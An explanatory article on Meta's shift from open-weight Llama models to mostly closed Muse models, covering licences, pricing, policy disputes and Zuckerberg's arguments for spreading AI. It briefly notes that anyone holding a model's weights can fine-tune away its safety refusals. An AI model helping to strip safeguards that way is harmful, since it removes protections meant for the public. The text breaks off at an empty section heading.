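# Meta's split between open and closed Muse models

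## Open weights, closed models and Meta's Llama years

Muse is Meta's family of AI models. On 15 October 2026, Meta let anyone download Muse Spark Open, a version of Muse Spark 1.2, and announced the release in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). It did not do the same for the newer Muse Spark 1.3 or for Muse Wonder, its strongest model, which it wants to keep proprietary, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

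### Weights, and what it means to publish them

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a short program that uses them to predict text. During training, the developer feeds the model text, compares its prediction for each next token (a word or a piece of one) with the actual one, and adjusts the weights to make later predictions slightly more accurate. Training accounts for most of the cost of building the model, and anyone who has the trained weights can run the model without paying to train it again.

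An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, under whatever licence the developer sets. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and people use it through the developer's apps or an API, a paid interface for programmers. Open source is a stricter standard, taken from ordinary software, that lets anyone use, study, modify and share the work for any purpose. Meta's models have fallen short of it. Time reported in July 2024 that critics of Llama, Meta's earlier model family, objected to the licence's restrictions on how people could use the models. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, makes a similar complaint about Muse Spark Open. When Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, writes "open source", he generally means open weights.

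Users who have a model's weights don't have to depend on the company that supplies it. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone. It can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the hospital's own material, and nobody else can alter or withdraw its copy. Zuckerberg stressed this last point around the time of LlamaCon, Meta's 2025 conference for developers. He said in Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI* that people who build on a closed company's API have to accept that the company can change it. These benefits are smaller for the biggest models, which few organisations have the hardware to run. Most users of such a model will rent it from a hosting company, which then handles their data, though they can move to another host that offers the same weights.

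A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up money and control. Hosting companies can sell access to the model in competition with the developer, unless the licence makes them pay, and rivals can copy and adapt the results of its research. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, gives this as the reason most leading laboratories keep their models private. The developer also can't monitor how people use copies that run elsewhere or block those who abuse them, as it could with a closed model, and it can't recall the files.

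A company that releases a model's weights also can't prevent others from removing its safety training. In April 2024, Dwarkesh Patel told Zuckerberg on the Dwarkesh Podcast that anyone with the weights could fine-tune away a model's refusals. Zuckerberg agreed and said he expected some people acting in bad faith to try.

Distillation matters for what Meta opens and what it keeps closed. It means training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. The larger model (the teacher) answers many prompts, and the developer trains the smaller one (the student) to answer the same way. The student is cheaper to run and often better than a model of its size trained only on raw text. A rival can also distill someone else's model. If that model is closed, the rival has to get the answers through the seller's app or API, where the seller may notice and cut it off. If the rival has the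 weights, it can generate as many answers as it likes on its own machines.

Parameters are another name for weights. Developers give a model's size as a count of its parameters, and many recent models have two counts. In a mixture-of-experts design, which gen-ai.news' *Welcome Muse Spark Open* (2026) describes, the model contains many specialised sub-networks and sends each input through only some of them. Total parameters are all the weights, and active parameters are those used for a given token. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion total parameters and 42 billion active ones, or about 5 per cent. Running it requires memory for all 816 billion, but the computing for each token is closer to that of a 42-billion-parameter model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) used all 405 billion of its weights on every token, so it needed about half the memory of Muse Spark Open at the same numerical precision,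 but nearly ten times the arithmetic per token.

### Llama and the letter of July 2024

Meta built its reputation for openness with Llama. In February 2023, it offered the first version only to researchers who applied, and copies soon leaked online. Llama 2 followed in July 2023 with a licence that allowed most commercial use, and Meta struck deals with the major cloud companies to offer it as a hosted service. Meta released the first Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, in April 2024. The 405-billion-parameter version arrived on 23 July 2024 as part of Llama 3.1. Meta called it the first open model to reach the frontier, the highest level of capability then available.

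Zuckerberg published a letter, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", alongside Llama 3.1. He argued partly from Meta's own interest. Apple's rules for the iPhone limit what Meta can build, and its App Store takes a share of Meta's revenue. Zuckerberg did not want to depend on another company's AI in the same way. If outside developers adopted Llama as their standard, Meta would get their improvements and have a platform that no competitor controlled.

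Three months earlier, he had cited the Open Compute Project to Patel as a precedent. Meta had published its server and data centre designs through the project, and the industry standardised on them. Suppliers' volumes rose, prices fell, and by his account Meta saved billions of dollars. He reasoned that if outsiders found a way to run Llama 10 per cent more cheaply, that saving alone would be worth a great deal on a budget of tens of billions.

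In the letter, Zuckerberg also addressed the commercial objection to releasing weights. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, so publishing the weights would cost them income. Meta earns its money from advertising, and he wrote that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue". That described Meta's business in 2024, and it would hold as long as Meta did not sell access to models.

The public half of Zuckerberg's case for openness was about power and safety. He argued that openness would spread the benefits of AI, prevent a few companies from controlling it, and reduce accidental harm by letting more people inspect the models. He also argued that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions, which have the computing power to run more of them, will be able to check criminals who can run only a few. He added that closing American models would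 not keep them from China, since most technology companies cannot stop a capable state from stealing their weights.

Critics objected most strongly to the computing-power argument. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group Control AI told Time that an attacker trying to cause a catastrophe needs to get lucky only once, while defenders need luck every time. He added that a virus can kill within days, but a treatment may take years to reach people. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, said that some large actors, especially authoritarian states, are themselves the danger. Miotti also said that Zuckerberg's answer to the risk of China stealing the technology was to give it away.

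The argument is most convincing for computer security, where a defender with a stronger model can find and fix holes before a weaker attacker uses them. It is much less convincing for biology. Zuckerberg had been much less confident in his April interview with Patel than he was in the letter. When Patel pressed him on biology, he conceded that he did not know whether everything in the world worked like software. He suggested keeping some dangerous knowledge out of the training data and having other AI systems that could counter a bad actor.

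Zuckerberg also wrote that he expected Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry from 2025. This forecast was in tension with his economic argument for openness. He had told Patel that publishing a model gives away no "crazy advantage", especially when competing models of similar quality exist. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) reports that doubters thought Meta gave its models away because it had come late to AI and wanted to open up the field. On either account, a company that is level with its rivals or behind them gives up little by publishing its models. A Llama that led the industry would have been the first whose release gave away a substantial advantage.

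### Llama 4 and Behemoth

Meta never had to make that choice with Llama. In April 2025 it released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a much larger third, Behemoth. All three were mixture-of-experts models, and Meta claimed that they beat closed competitors in three size classes, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an article on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI. Developers were unimpressed, and a year later Fortune (2026) wrote that Llama 4 "was widely panned as a dud". Some critics alleged that its training data had contained the answers to benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, which would inflate its scores.

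Behemoth was supposed to be Meta's strongest model. It had about 2 trillion total parameters, according to Analytics India Magazine, and Meta had already used it as the teacher from which it distilled Maverick. Meta postponed Behemoth's release to June 2025 and then to "fall or later", though it had never publicly committed to a date, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Fortune's *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025). Engineers were struggling to improve the model. Some employees doubted that it improved enough on its predecessors to justify a release, and senior executives blamed the Llama 4 team, according to the same Journal reporting, cited in TechRepublic's *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch*.

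Zuckerberg then rebuilt Meta's AI effort. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. Wang ran a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which hired researchers on pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

In July the New York Times reported that leading members of the new lab had discussed dropping Behemoth and developing a closed model instead. BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, which carries TechCrunch's account, adds that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because of disappointing internal results, and reportedly stopped testing it once the new lab opened. A Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company's position on open source was "unchanged" and that it had never released everything it developed.

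Meta did not release Behemoth in the months that followed. It apparently did not release Llama 4.1 or 4.2 either, although Zuckerberg had reported good progress on them at the end of July. Muse Spark, a closed model that Meta launched in April 2026, was the company's first new model in a year, according to *Life After Llama*, another DeepLearning.AI article.

Behemoth's disappearance is weak evidence of Meta's views on openness. The reports of the delay all attributed it to poor performance, and a company is likely to hold back a model it finds disappointing whether or not it favours open weights. The discussions inside the new lab are better evidence because they concerned what to do with the next model. But they were only discussions, and Zuckerberg would have had to approve any change.

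### The letter of July 2025

Zuckerberg gave his own view on 30 July 2025, in a short letter titled *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that superintelligence, which he defined to investors that day as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way, was now in sight, and that Meta wanted everyone to have one of their own. He also wrote that it would bring new safety concerns, so Meta would have to be rigorous about reducing the risks and "careful about what we choose to open source". This is the letter's only mention of open source. The commentator M.G. Siegler quoted the passage and added, "Bye bye open source." Nolan more cautiously took it as a sign that Meta might be preparing to scale back open source.

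Neither letter contains a promise to publish any particular future model. In the 2024 letter, Zuckerberg firmly stated the principle that open source is "necessary for a positive AI future", and he backed it by publishing Meta's largest model the same day. He expected Llama to take the lead but did not promise it would. He also did not write that Meta would go on opening the best model it had, though a reader could easily infer this from the principle and the forecast together.

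Meta's firm promise in 2025 was to bring personal superintelligence to everyone, and Zuckerberg pointed to the company's ability to deliver new technology "to billions of people across our products". A free app that runs on a closed model would keep that promise. In 2024 Meta had presented publishing weights as the way to spread the benefits of AI, but now it would decide case by case whether to publish them. Safety, which had been an argument for openness in the 2024 letter, was the stated reason to hold back in the 2025 letter.

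Zuckerberg had expressed this caution before either letter, in the April 2024 interview. He said that he was strongly in favour of open source but had not "committed to releasing every single thing that we do". Meta would not publish a model, he said, if its capabilities changed in some qualitative way and Meta felt that releasing it would be irresponsible. He declined to name the capability that would lead Meta to withhold a model, but said the test was whether Meta could mitigate a harmful behaviour once it had seen it.

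Zuckerberg also had a commercial condition. When Patel asked whether he would publish a perfectly safe model that had cost $10 billion to develop, he answered, "As long as it's helping us." He compared models to Meta's other software, where the company publishes infrastructure but keeps Instagram's code private. If the model became more of the product, he said, opening it would be a "trickier economic calculation", because Meta would be turning its own product into a commodity. He did not think this had happened yet.

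So Zuckerberg had some grounds for telling investors, a few hours after the second letter, that his thinking on open source had not "particularly changed". He was answering a JPMorgan analyst on Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), and he said Meta had always opened some models and kept others closed. He also gave two reasons for keeping models closed that were not in the letter: some were becoming too big for most other people to use, and publishing those might mainly help competitors.

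The point about size is the weaker of the two. Few people could run the 405-billion-parameter model at home in 2024 either, but Meta published it for hosting companies to serve and developers to distil. The worry about competitors is a new form of the commercial condition from the interview and has nothing to do with safety. Someone who read only the letter would have thought safety was the only reason.

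On the same call, Zuckerberg said he expected Meta to "continue to produce and share leading open source models". A year earlier, he had expected Llama to lead the whole industry. Meta could meet the new expectation without releasing its best model, since a leading open model can still be weaker than its developer's closed flagship.

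## Muse Spark: the first flagship Meta launched closed

Meta launched its flagship (a developer's own strongest released model), Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 without publishing its weights. Eight months earlier, Zuckerberg had told investors to expect more leading open models. Muse Spark was the first model from Wang's Meta Superintelligence Labs.

### The launch of 8 April 2026

Wang's group spent nine months on the model and replaced the infrastructure, architecture and data pipelines behind Llama. Meta delayed the launch earlier in the year because the model fell short of rivals in internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing, according to The Next Web's *Meta's Muse Spark is here* (2026). Muse Spark accepts text, images and speech and outputs text. It was also Meta's first reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in steps before answering.

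In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the announcement on its news site, Meta called the model its most powerful yet and also "small and fast by design", with larger ones in development. In a longer technical post with the same title (2026), Meta claimed that its new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the training compute. It did not disclose the number of parameters. If the model really was small, its size can't have been the reason Meta kept it closed, though Zuckerberg had told investors in 2025 that some models were getting too big for most others to use.

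Muse Spark came close to the best models of that month but did not match them. It scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from ten benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each scored 57 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53, which put Meta fourth, according to *Life After Llama*. The gap was wider in coding, where Muse Spark scored 47 on a separate index and GPT-5.4 scored 57. It was wider still on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where The Next Web reports 42.5 for Muse Spark and about 76 for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Muse Spark did lead on HealthBench Hard, a test of answers to medical questions, with 42.8 per cent to GPT-5.4's 40.1. Meta had worked with more than 1,000 physicians on its health training data.

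The health score comes from Meta's own tests, and Meta's record with such tests is poor. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) recalls that Meta admitted after the Llama 4 launch that it had used specialised, unreleased versions of the model to raise its published scores. The fourth-place ranking is more reliable because Artificial Analysis does its own scoring. It also fits a Meta executive's statement to the news site Axios at the launch that the model was not a new state of the art (*Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*, 2026).

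Muse Spark was free to use in the Meta AI app and on meta.ai, within limits that Meta might set. In May Meta began adding it to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger, Threads and its smart glasses. Muse Spark was replacing the Llama models that had run Meta's chatbots, according to Open's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset*. Outside Meta's products, only selected partners had access, through a private API preview. Kahn called this "even more proprietary" than the paid models of Meta's rivals, which outside developers could pay to use.

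### What Meta promised about open models

Meta and its executives differed that day in how firmly they spoke about future open models. Meta was least firm in its own announcement, writing "we hope to open-source future versions of the model". Wang, quoted by crypto.news, mentioned "plans to open-source future versions". Zuckerberg wrote on Threads of "new open source models". Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the Muse family will include them, though "will" is the reporter's word. Meta's technical post does not mention open weights.

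None of this wording sets a date or a capability level for an open Muse model. "Future versions" also excludes the model Meta launched that day. Meta could have kept its word by releasing a small open model a year later.

Two days before the launch, Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026), citing unnamed sources, that Meta planned to offer open versions of the new models "eventually". Meta first wanted to keep some pieces proprietary and make sure that the open versions added no new safety risks. Wang had also indicated that some of the largest new models would stay closed. Siegler remarked that the statement depended heavily on the word "eventually", and he compared the plan to what Google and OpenAI already did.

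Axios's sources described a two-tier release, in which a developer opens a weaker model and keeps its flagship closed. Meta did roughly this in October. The Next Web read Meta's stated hope as a way of presenting the closure as temporary, but Axios's sources had already indicated that some of the largest models would stay closed.

### Muse Spark 1.1 and the paid API

Meta did not charge the public for Muse Spark in April. On 9 July 2026 it released Muse Spark 1.1, which was better at coding and at long tasks that involve other software, and opened the Meta Model API to developers in the United States as a public preview. Quartz (2026) reported that this was the first time Meta had charged businesses for access to one of its models. Meta had offered Llama through an API before, but as a preview with limits on each team's requests (*Rate limits*). Developers who wanted more could download the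 weights.

Zuckerberg himself linked the new business to the closed weights, telling Bloomberg that "since this is not an open source model," it was probably Meta's first "real serious API". In *Your AI Margin is Meta's Opportunity*, Siegler quotes the interview and marvels at how casually Zuckerberg had set open source aside.

Meta charged API customers $1.25 per million input tokens (the text a customer sends) and $4.25 per million output tokens (the text the model writes). Reasoning counts as output, according to *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API* (de Paola, Treacy and Walters, 2026). A model that reasons at length therefore costs more than its rate suggests.

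The table compares this with other American models. OpenAI's prices come from its June announcement, which Willison (2026) quotes. The price of Claude Opus 4.8 comes from Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), and those of Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 come from SiliconANGLE (2026). The price of Claude Sonnet 5 comes from an August list in Morph's *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). The last column gives the cost of a job with a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens.

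| Model | Developer | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Example job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | $1.25 | $4.25 | $2.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | $1.00 | $6.00 | $2.20 |
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | $2.00 | $6.00 | $3.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | $2.00 | $10.00 | $4.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | $2.50 | $15.00 | $5.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | $5.00 | $25.00 | $10.00 |
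| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $5.00 | $30.00 | $11.00 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | $10.00 | $50.00 | $20.00 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro charged $12 for output, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026).

Zuckerberg put Meta's prices at about 25 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic charged for comparable models. Meta's input price was exactly 25 per cent of the price for Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and its output price was an even smaller share. But "comparable" is generous. *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) notes that Muse Spark 1.1 was behind both companies' newest flagships on one coding leaderboard.

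The discount was small or absent compared with models of similar ability. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives Muse Spark 1.1 a score of 51 on the Intelligence Index, level with GPT-5.6 Luna and with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and two points behind Sonnet 5. The index had changed since April, so this is not a fall from the earlier score of 52. Artificial Analysis also measured cost per task, which takes account of how many tokens each model uses, and found that Muse Spark 1.1 cost $0.26 and Luna $0.21.

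Three weeks later, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 per cent, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026). The example job then cost $0.44 on Luna. Meta kept its standard rate for Muse Spark 1.3 at $1.25 for input and $4.25 for output.

### Why a company that sells access keeps the weights

If Meta had published the weights of Muse Spark 1.1 on the day it opened the API, a hosting company could have sold the same model for little more than the cost of running it, since it had no training costs to recover. Meta would have had to match that price or lose customers, unless its licence required the host to pay. When Meta gave Llama away, it had no such sales to lose.

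It is less clear how much income was at stake in July 2026. Siegler estimated that advertising still brought in about 98 per cent of Meta's revenue. Peers wrote in The Information that Meta apparently meant to spend a fortune subsidising use of the model to win customers from rivals. If Meta was selling below cost, another company hosting the model would have struggled to undercut it, so Meta would have lost little income that year by publishing the weights.

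Future income mattered more. Siegler sees the API as a first step towards a Meta cloud business. Meta had reason to want one because investors were asking what it would get for its capital spending, which it expected to rise from about $72 billion in 2025 to between $115 billion and $135 billion in 2026.

Meta also gets data when customers use a model on its servers. With Muse Spark 1.3, Meta added a second rate for customers who let it use their data to improve its products. Meta's developer site lists this rate as $0.10 for input and $0.20 for output, so Meta gives up about 95 per cent of its output fee in exchange for the data. If someone ran the weights elsewhere, Meta would get neither the fee nor the data.

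Sales are a weaker explanation for Meta's decision to withhold the weights in April, because it didn't open the paid API until three months later, though the private preview suggests that it already had business customers in mind. Meta gave no reason in either launch post. The Next Web argued that a company trying to catch up does not want to show rivals its design. This fits Meta's secrecy about the model's architecture, since anyone who downloads a model's weights can work out its size and structure. Safety may also have been a factor, since Wang has said that Muse Spark was unsuitable for opening.

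By July the argument about rivals was weaker. GLM-5.2 had the same Intelligence Index score as Muse Spark 1.1, and The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 API pricing squeezes OpenAI and Anthropic* describes it as one of the Chinese open models pushing prices down. Zuckerberg had told Patel in 2024 that publishing a model gives away little when others of similar quality exist. By that reasoning, Meta could have opened Muse Spark 1.1. Meta may still have had methods worth hiding, despite the equal scores, and unlike in 2024 it had paying customers to protect.

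### The reaction of Llama's users

People had downloaded Llama models 1.2 billion times by early 2026, according to crypto.news, and many developers had built projects on them. *Life After Llama* reports that the closed release worried these developers. Their existing copies of Llama still worked, but Meta had released no open successor. Most of them could not build on Muse Spark until July. After that, those in the United States could pay to use it but could not download it.

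In *Notes on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1*, the software engineer Addy Osmani collected comments from Hacker News, a forum for programmers. One commenter wrote that Llama had been the face of open-source AI for a couple of years and that the change had come suddenly. Another, in Osmani's summary, thought Meta had made a major mistake but could still fix it. Others were pleased with the low price. Some commenters saw the closure as a loss even when they liked the product, though a few comments from one forum can't establish how many developers moved to other models.

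Osmani defended Meta by pointing out that it had said it hoped to open future versions. Quartz reports that Wang went slightly further on 9 July, saying that an open version was in development but giving no date. Meta did not mention open weights in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), its announcement of the new model. The Decoder took the second closed release as a sign that Meta had moved on from the Llama strategy.

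Muse Spark was the first flagship model Meta launched closed. Meta had published Llama 3.1 405B, then its largest model, on the day it launched, and charged no one for access. It put Muse Spark into its own apps, then sold access to the model's successor. Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder are also closed, and Meta still charges for its API.

Meta released open weights for a Muse Spark model in October, six months after the first Muse Spark. The release was a version of Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta had said in August it planned to open (Fortune, 2026). Osmani had written in July that even a "slightly-behind open release alongside the closed flagship" would do Meta enormous good with developers.

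## Muse Glimmer and the promise to open Muse Spark 1.2

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026, sixteen months after Llama 4. It published a small model called Muse Glimmer and promised to open a version of the much stronger Muse Spark 1.2. In the weeks before, officials in Washington had debated a ban on Chinese open-weight models, and Meta had joined other companies in publicly supporting open weights.

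### The dispute of July 2026

The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched its open flagship, Kimi K3, on 16 July. Nusca's *What will the White House do about China's new AI models?* (2026) reports that K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model, and that demand was so strong that Moonshot paused subscriptions. American companies were already turning to Chinese open models because they cost less. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described K3 as just about as good as American technology.

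In 2025, the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. The White House considered making American companies that hosted Chinese models liable for security breaches. Other officials who wanted to protect innovation blocked both ideas.

K3 revived them. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises New York Times reporting that the White House chief of staff and the Treasury and commerce secretaries spent weeks debating how far to intervene. The options included sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's closed model Fable.

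The Times reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, and that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared those two companies would win over the White House and lock in their lead. Neither company publicly asked for a ban. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman made clear to journalists on 23 July, without saying so directly, that he did not support one. According to Just Security, Anthropic opposed a "blanket ban on open-weights models" but wanted policies to stop companies in authoritarian states from distilling American models.

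On 24 July, 179 companies, including Meta, signed a letter reproduced in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon added their names later, and Anthropic did not sign. The signatories conceded that published weights cannot be recalled and that modified copies are hard to trace, but argued that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. They also defended distillation as a common and legitimate technique.

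The letter does not mention China or commit its signatories to opening a model. It recommends "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems" and using cheaper, specialised models for everything else. A company with a closed flagship model, such as Meta, could comfortably sign it.

The administration backed away from a ban for the time being. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported on 5 August that the framework left open models alone. The dispute may have made August a good time for Meta to announce an open model, but it can't have prompted the plan, because Wang had said on 9 July, a week before K3, that an open version of Muse Spark was in development.

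### The closed launch of Muse Spark 1.2

Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 on 5 August, together with Muse Code, a tool for writing and debugging software. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI coding tool powered by Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) describes the tool as a competitor to Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

Muse Spark 1.2 was mainly an update for coding. In its announcement, quoted in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (Willison, 2026), Meta says it used much more computing power on coding tasks than it had for version 1.1. It also trained the model inside Muse Code, sampling many working sessions and keeping the good ones as training material. On Meta's own charts, Muse Spark 1.2 scored 82.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, up from 76.2 per cent for version 1.1. Its score on DeepSWE, which tests longer programming work, rose from 53.0 to 59.3 per cent,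 according to DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code*.

Meta published neither this model's weights nor its number of parameters. It charged the same standard price as for version 1.1 but introduced a much lower rate for customers who share their data. Muse Spark 1.3 also has the lower rate.

Five days later, Meta promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2. It had probably planned to sell access first and publish the weights afterwards, since it is unlikely to have changed its mind so quickly.

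### What Muse Glimmer can do

Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, about 2 billion of them in a part that processes images. It is a dense model, so it uses all of its weights on every token.

Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark. A commentator cited in Latent Space's *Muse Glimmer and Spark* describes the method as logit distillation, in which the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to all possible next tokens. Those probabilities contain far more information than finished text, but sellers of closed models rarely give customers more than a small part of them. Meta could therefore learn more from Muse Spark than a rival could through the API. According to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, Meta also trained Glimmer on long documents and on records of work by agents, which are models that use outside tools to carry out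 tasks over many steps.

Meta designed Glimmer to run on people's own computers. At the usual 16 bits per weight, it needs about 60 gigabytes of memory and fits on one data-centre chip. At 4 bits, which reduces accuracy somewhat, it needs about 18 gigabytes and runs on a high-end laptop or gaming graphics card, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026). Long conversations add little to this memory use because three of every four layers use only the last 2,048 tokens, as Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) explains.

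The table compares Glimmer with two open models of about the same size, Gemma 4 31B from Google and Qwen3.6 27B from the Chinese company Alibaba. The first row comes from Artificial Analysis and the others from Hugging Face, which collected the published scores.

| Test | What it measures | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | Average over many tests | 35 | 30 | 38 |
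| MCP Atlas | Use of outside tools | 75.5 | 54.2 | 62.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 76.0 | 66.6 | 77.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Work at the command line | 51.7 | 43.4 | 60.7 |
| GDPval-AA | Office work (human baseline 1,000) | 953 | 811 | 1,141 |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 94.7 | 89.2 | 94.1 |

Glimmer beats Gemma on 19 of the 22 capability tests in Hugging Face's list, but it beats Qwen on only 12 and trails it on the overall index. Constellation Research's claim that Glimmer outperforms both is therefore fair only for Gemma. Glimmer is strongest at using tools and weak at declining questions it cannot answer correctly. Artificial Analysis found that when Glimmer did not answer a factual question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 82 per cent of the time instead of declining, compared with 49 per cent for Qwen.

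Glimmer was a large advance on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's last open release, scoring 21 points more on the index. But it was 22 points behind Muse Spark 1.2, which scored 57. Artificial Analysis called the result a "two-tier Meta lineup".

Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the model with almost no conditions. This was the most generous licence Meta had used for an open model of this kind. Meta had released its earlier models under its own Llama licences, which Willison (2026) calls "janky" in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*. Users still don't get everything that went into making Glimmer, as The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* points out, so they can modify the model but not rebuild it.

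Meta gave up little income by publishing Glimmer. It did not sell the model on its API at launch, and Glimmer is no substitute for Muse Spark 1.2 on long coding jobs. Some customers might choose Glimmer for simple or private work, but they could already use Qwen for that.

### What Meta promised to open

Meta's promise to open Muse Spark 1.2 mattered more than Glimmer. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg*, Meta planned to open the weights of "a version" of the model "in coming weeks". Wang wrote on X that an open-weight version was coming soon.

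Zuckerberg was vaguer in the long essay he published that morning, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote that Meta "continues to be strongly supportive of open source" and that "we will resume releasing some open source models soon", acknowledging that Meta had stopped. The essay never names Muse Spark 1.2. It doesn't say how capable the open models will be or set a maximum release lag, the time between a model's closed launch and the publication of its weights. It also doesn't commit Meta to opening any particular model after the first few.

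Meta had therefore committed to opening a version of one named model within weeks, which was much firmer than its hope in April to open "future versions". Muse Spark 1.2 was Meta's flagship on 10 August, so publishing the complete weights that day would have opened the best model Meta had released. But because Meta promised only "a version" in the "coming weeks", it could change the model first and had time to release a successor. Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), and kept its promise on 15 October, a little over nine weeks after making it.

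### Zuckerberg's case for spreading superintelligence

Zuckerberg made his case in the Wall Street Journal on 28 July 2026, in a piece the Marquette University archive lists as *The AI Future Is for Everyone*. The August essay develops the argument over about 6,500 words.

Zuckerberg starts by arguing that people want incompatible things, so a single superintelligence would have to put some people's values above others' and could not be benevolent to everyone. Many researchers hope to align a superintelligence, which means making it act on the right goals, but he argues that more time and better technology would not resolve this conflict.

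His alternative is a balance of power. In a democracy, people and institutions with competing interests restrain one another, and he expects people with superintelligent agents to do the same. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person could win in court with a bad case. If everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side can often afford much better legal help.

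Meta's essay applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost any system. If everyone had one, people would use theirs to find and repair flaws in their own systems, making all systems safer. Criminals would have one too, but Zuckerberg repeats his 2024 argument that defenders will have more computing power.

Zuckerberg gives the example of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and used such models to patch vulnerabilities after an attack. Lawfare quotes a company that investigated an intrusion with an open-weight model on its own machines. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and the company's sensitive data never left its control.

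Repairs take time, though, and an attacker can use a flaw as soon as a model finds it. Zuckerberg allows for this by proposing that laboratories give the government unfinished versions of new models, so that it can secure critical systems before the public release. His proposal implies that universal access would not make everyone safer at once.

He is more hesitant about biology, as he was when he spoke with Patel in 2024. He recommends speeding up the approval of treatments and controlling dangerous materials, which he thinks will be easier than controlling knowledge. He would adjust the strategy if "harmful examples emerge". Waiting for examples is a reasonable way to handle small harms, but the first example could be a pandemic.

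He thinks the greatest danger is that laboratories will train powerful models and keep them to themselves. An AI that improved itself might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity, and its owner could then overpower everyone else. He wants several laboratories to keep pace with one another and devote most of their computing to users' goals.

Open source supports this balance because it keeps AI from becoming centralised. Zuckerberg opposed restrictions on foreign open models because they would leave Americans with worse tools, and he wanted American open models to win by being the best. He blamed part of the American models' disadvantage on training data rules that foreign laboratories do not face. He also defended distillation, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

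This principle is hard to reconcile with his wish for American leadership. He supports export controls on chips because they slow foreign laboratories, but the freedom to distill would help those laboratories catch up. It would also permit much of what Kratsios accused Moonshot of doing. Meta was behind the frontier, so it probably had more to gain from learning from stronger models than from stopping weaker competitors from learning from its own.

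### Whether the argument supports opening only weaker models

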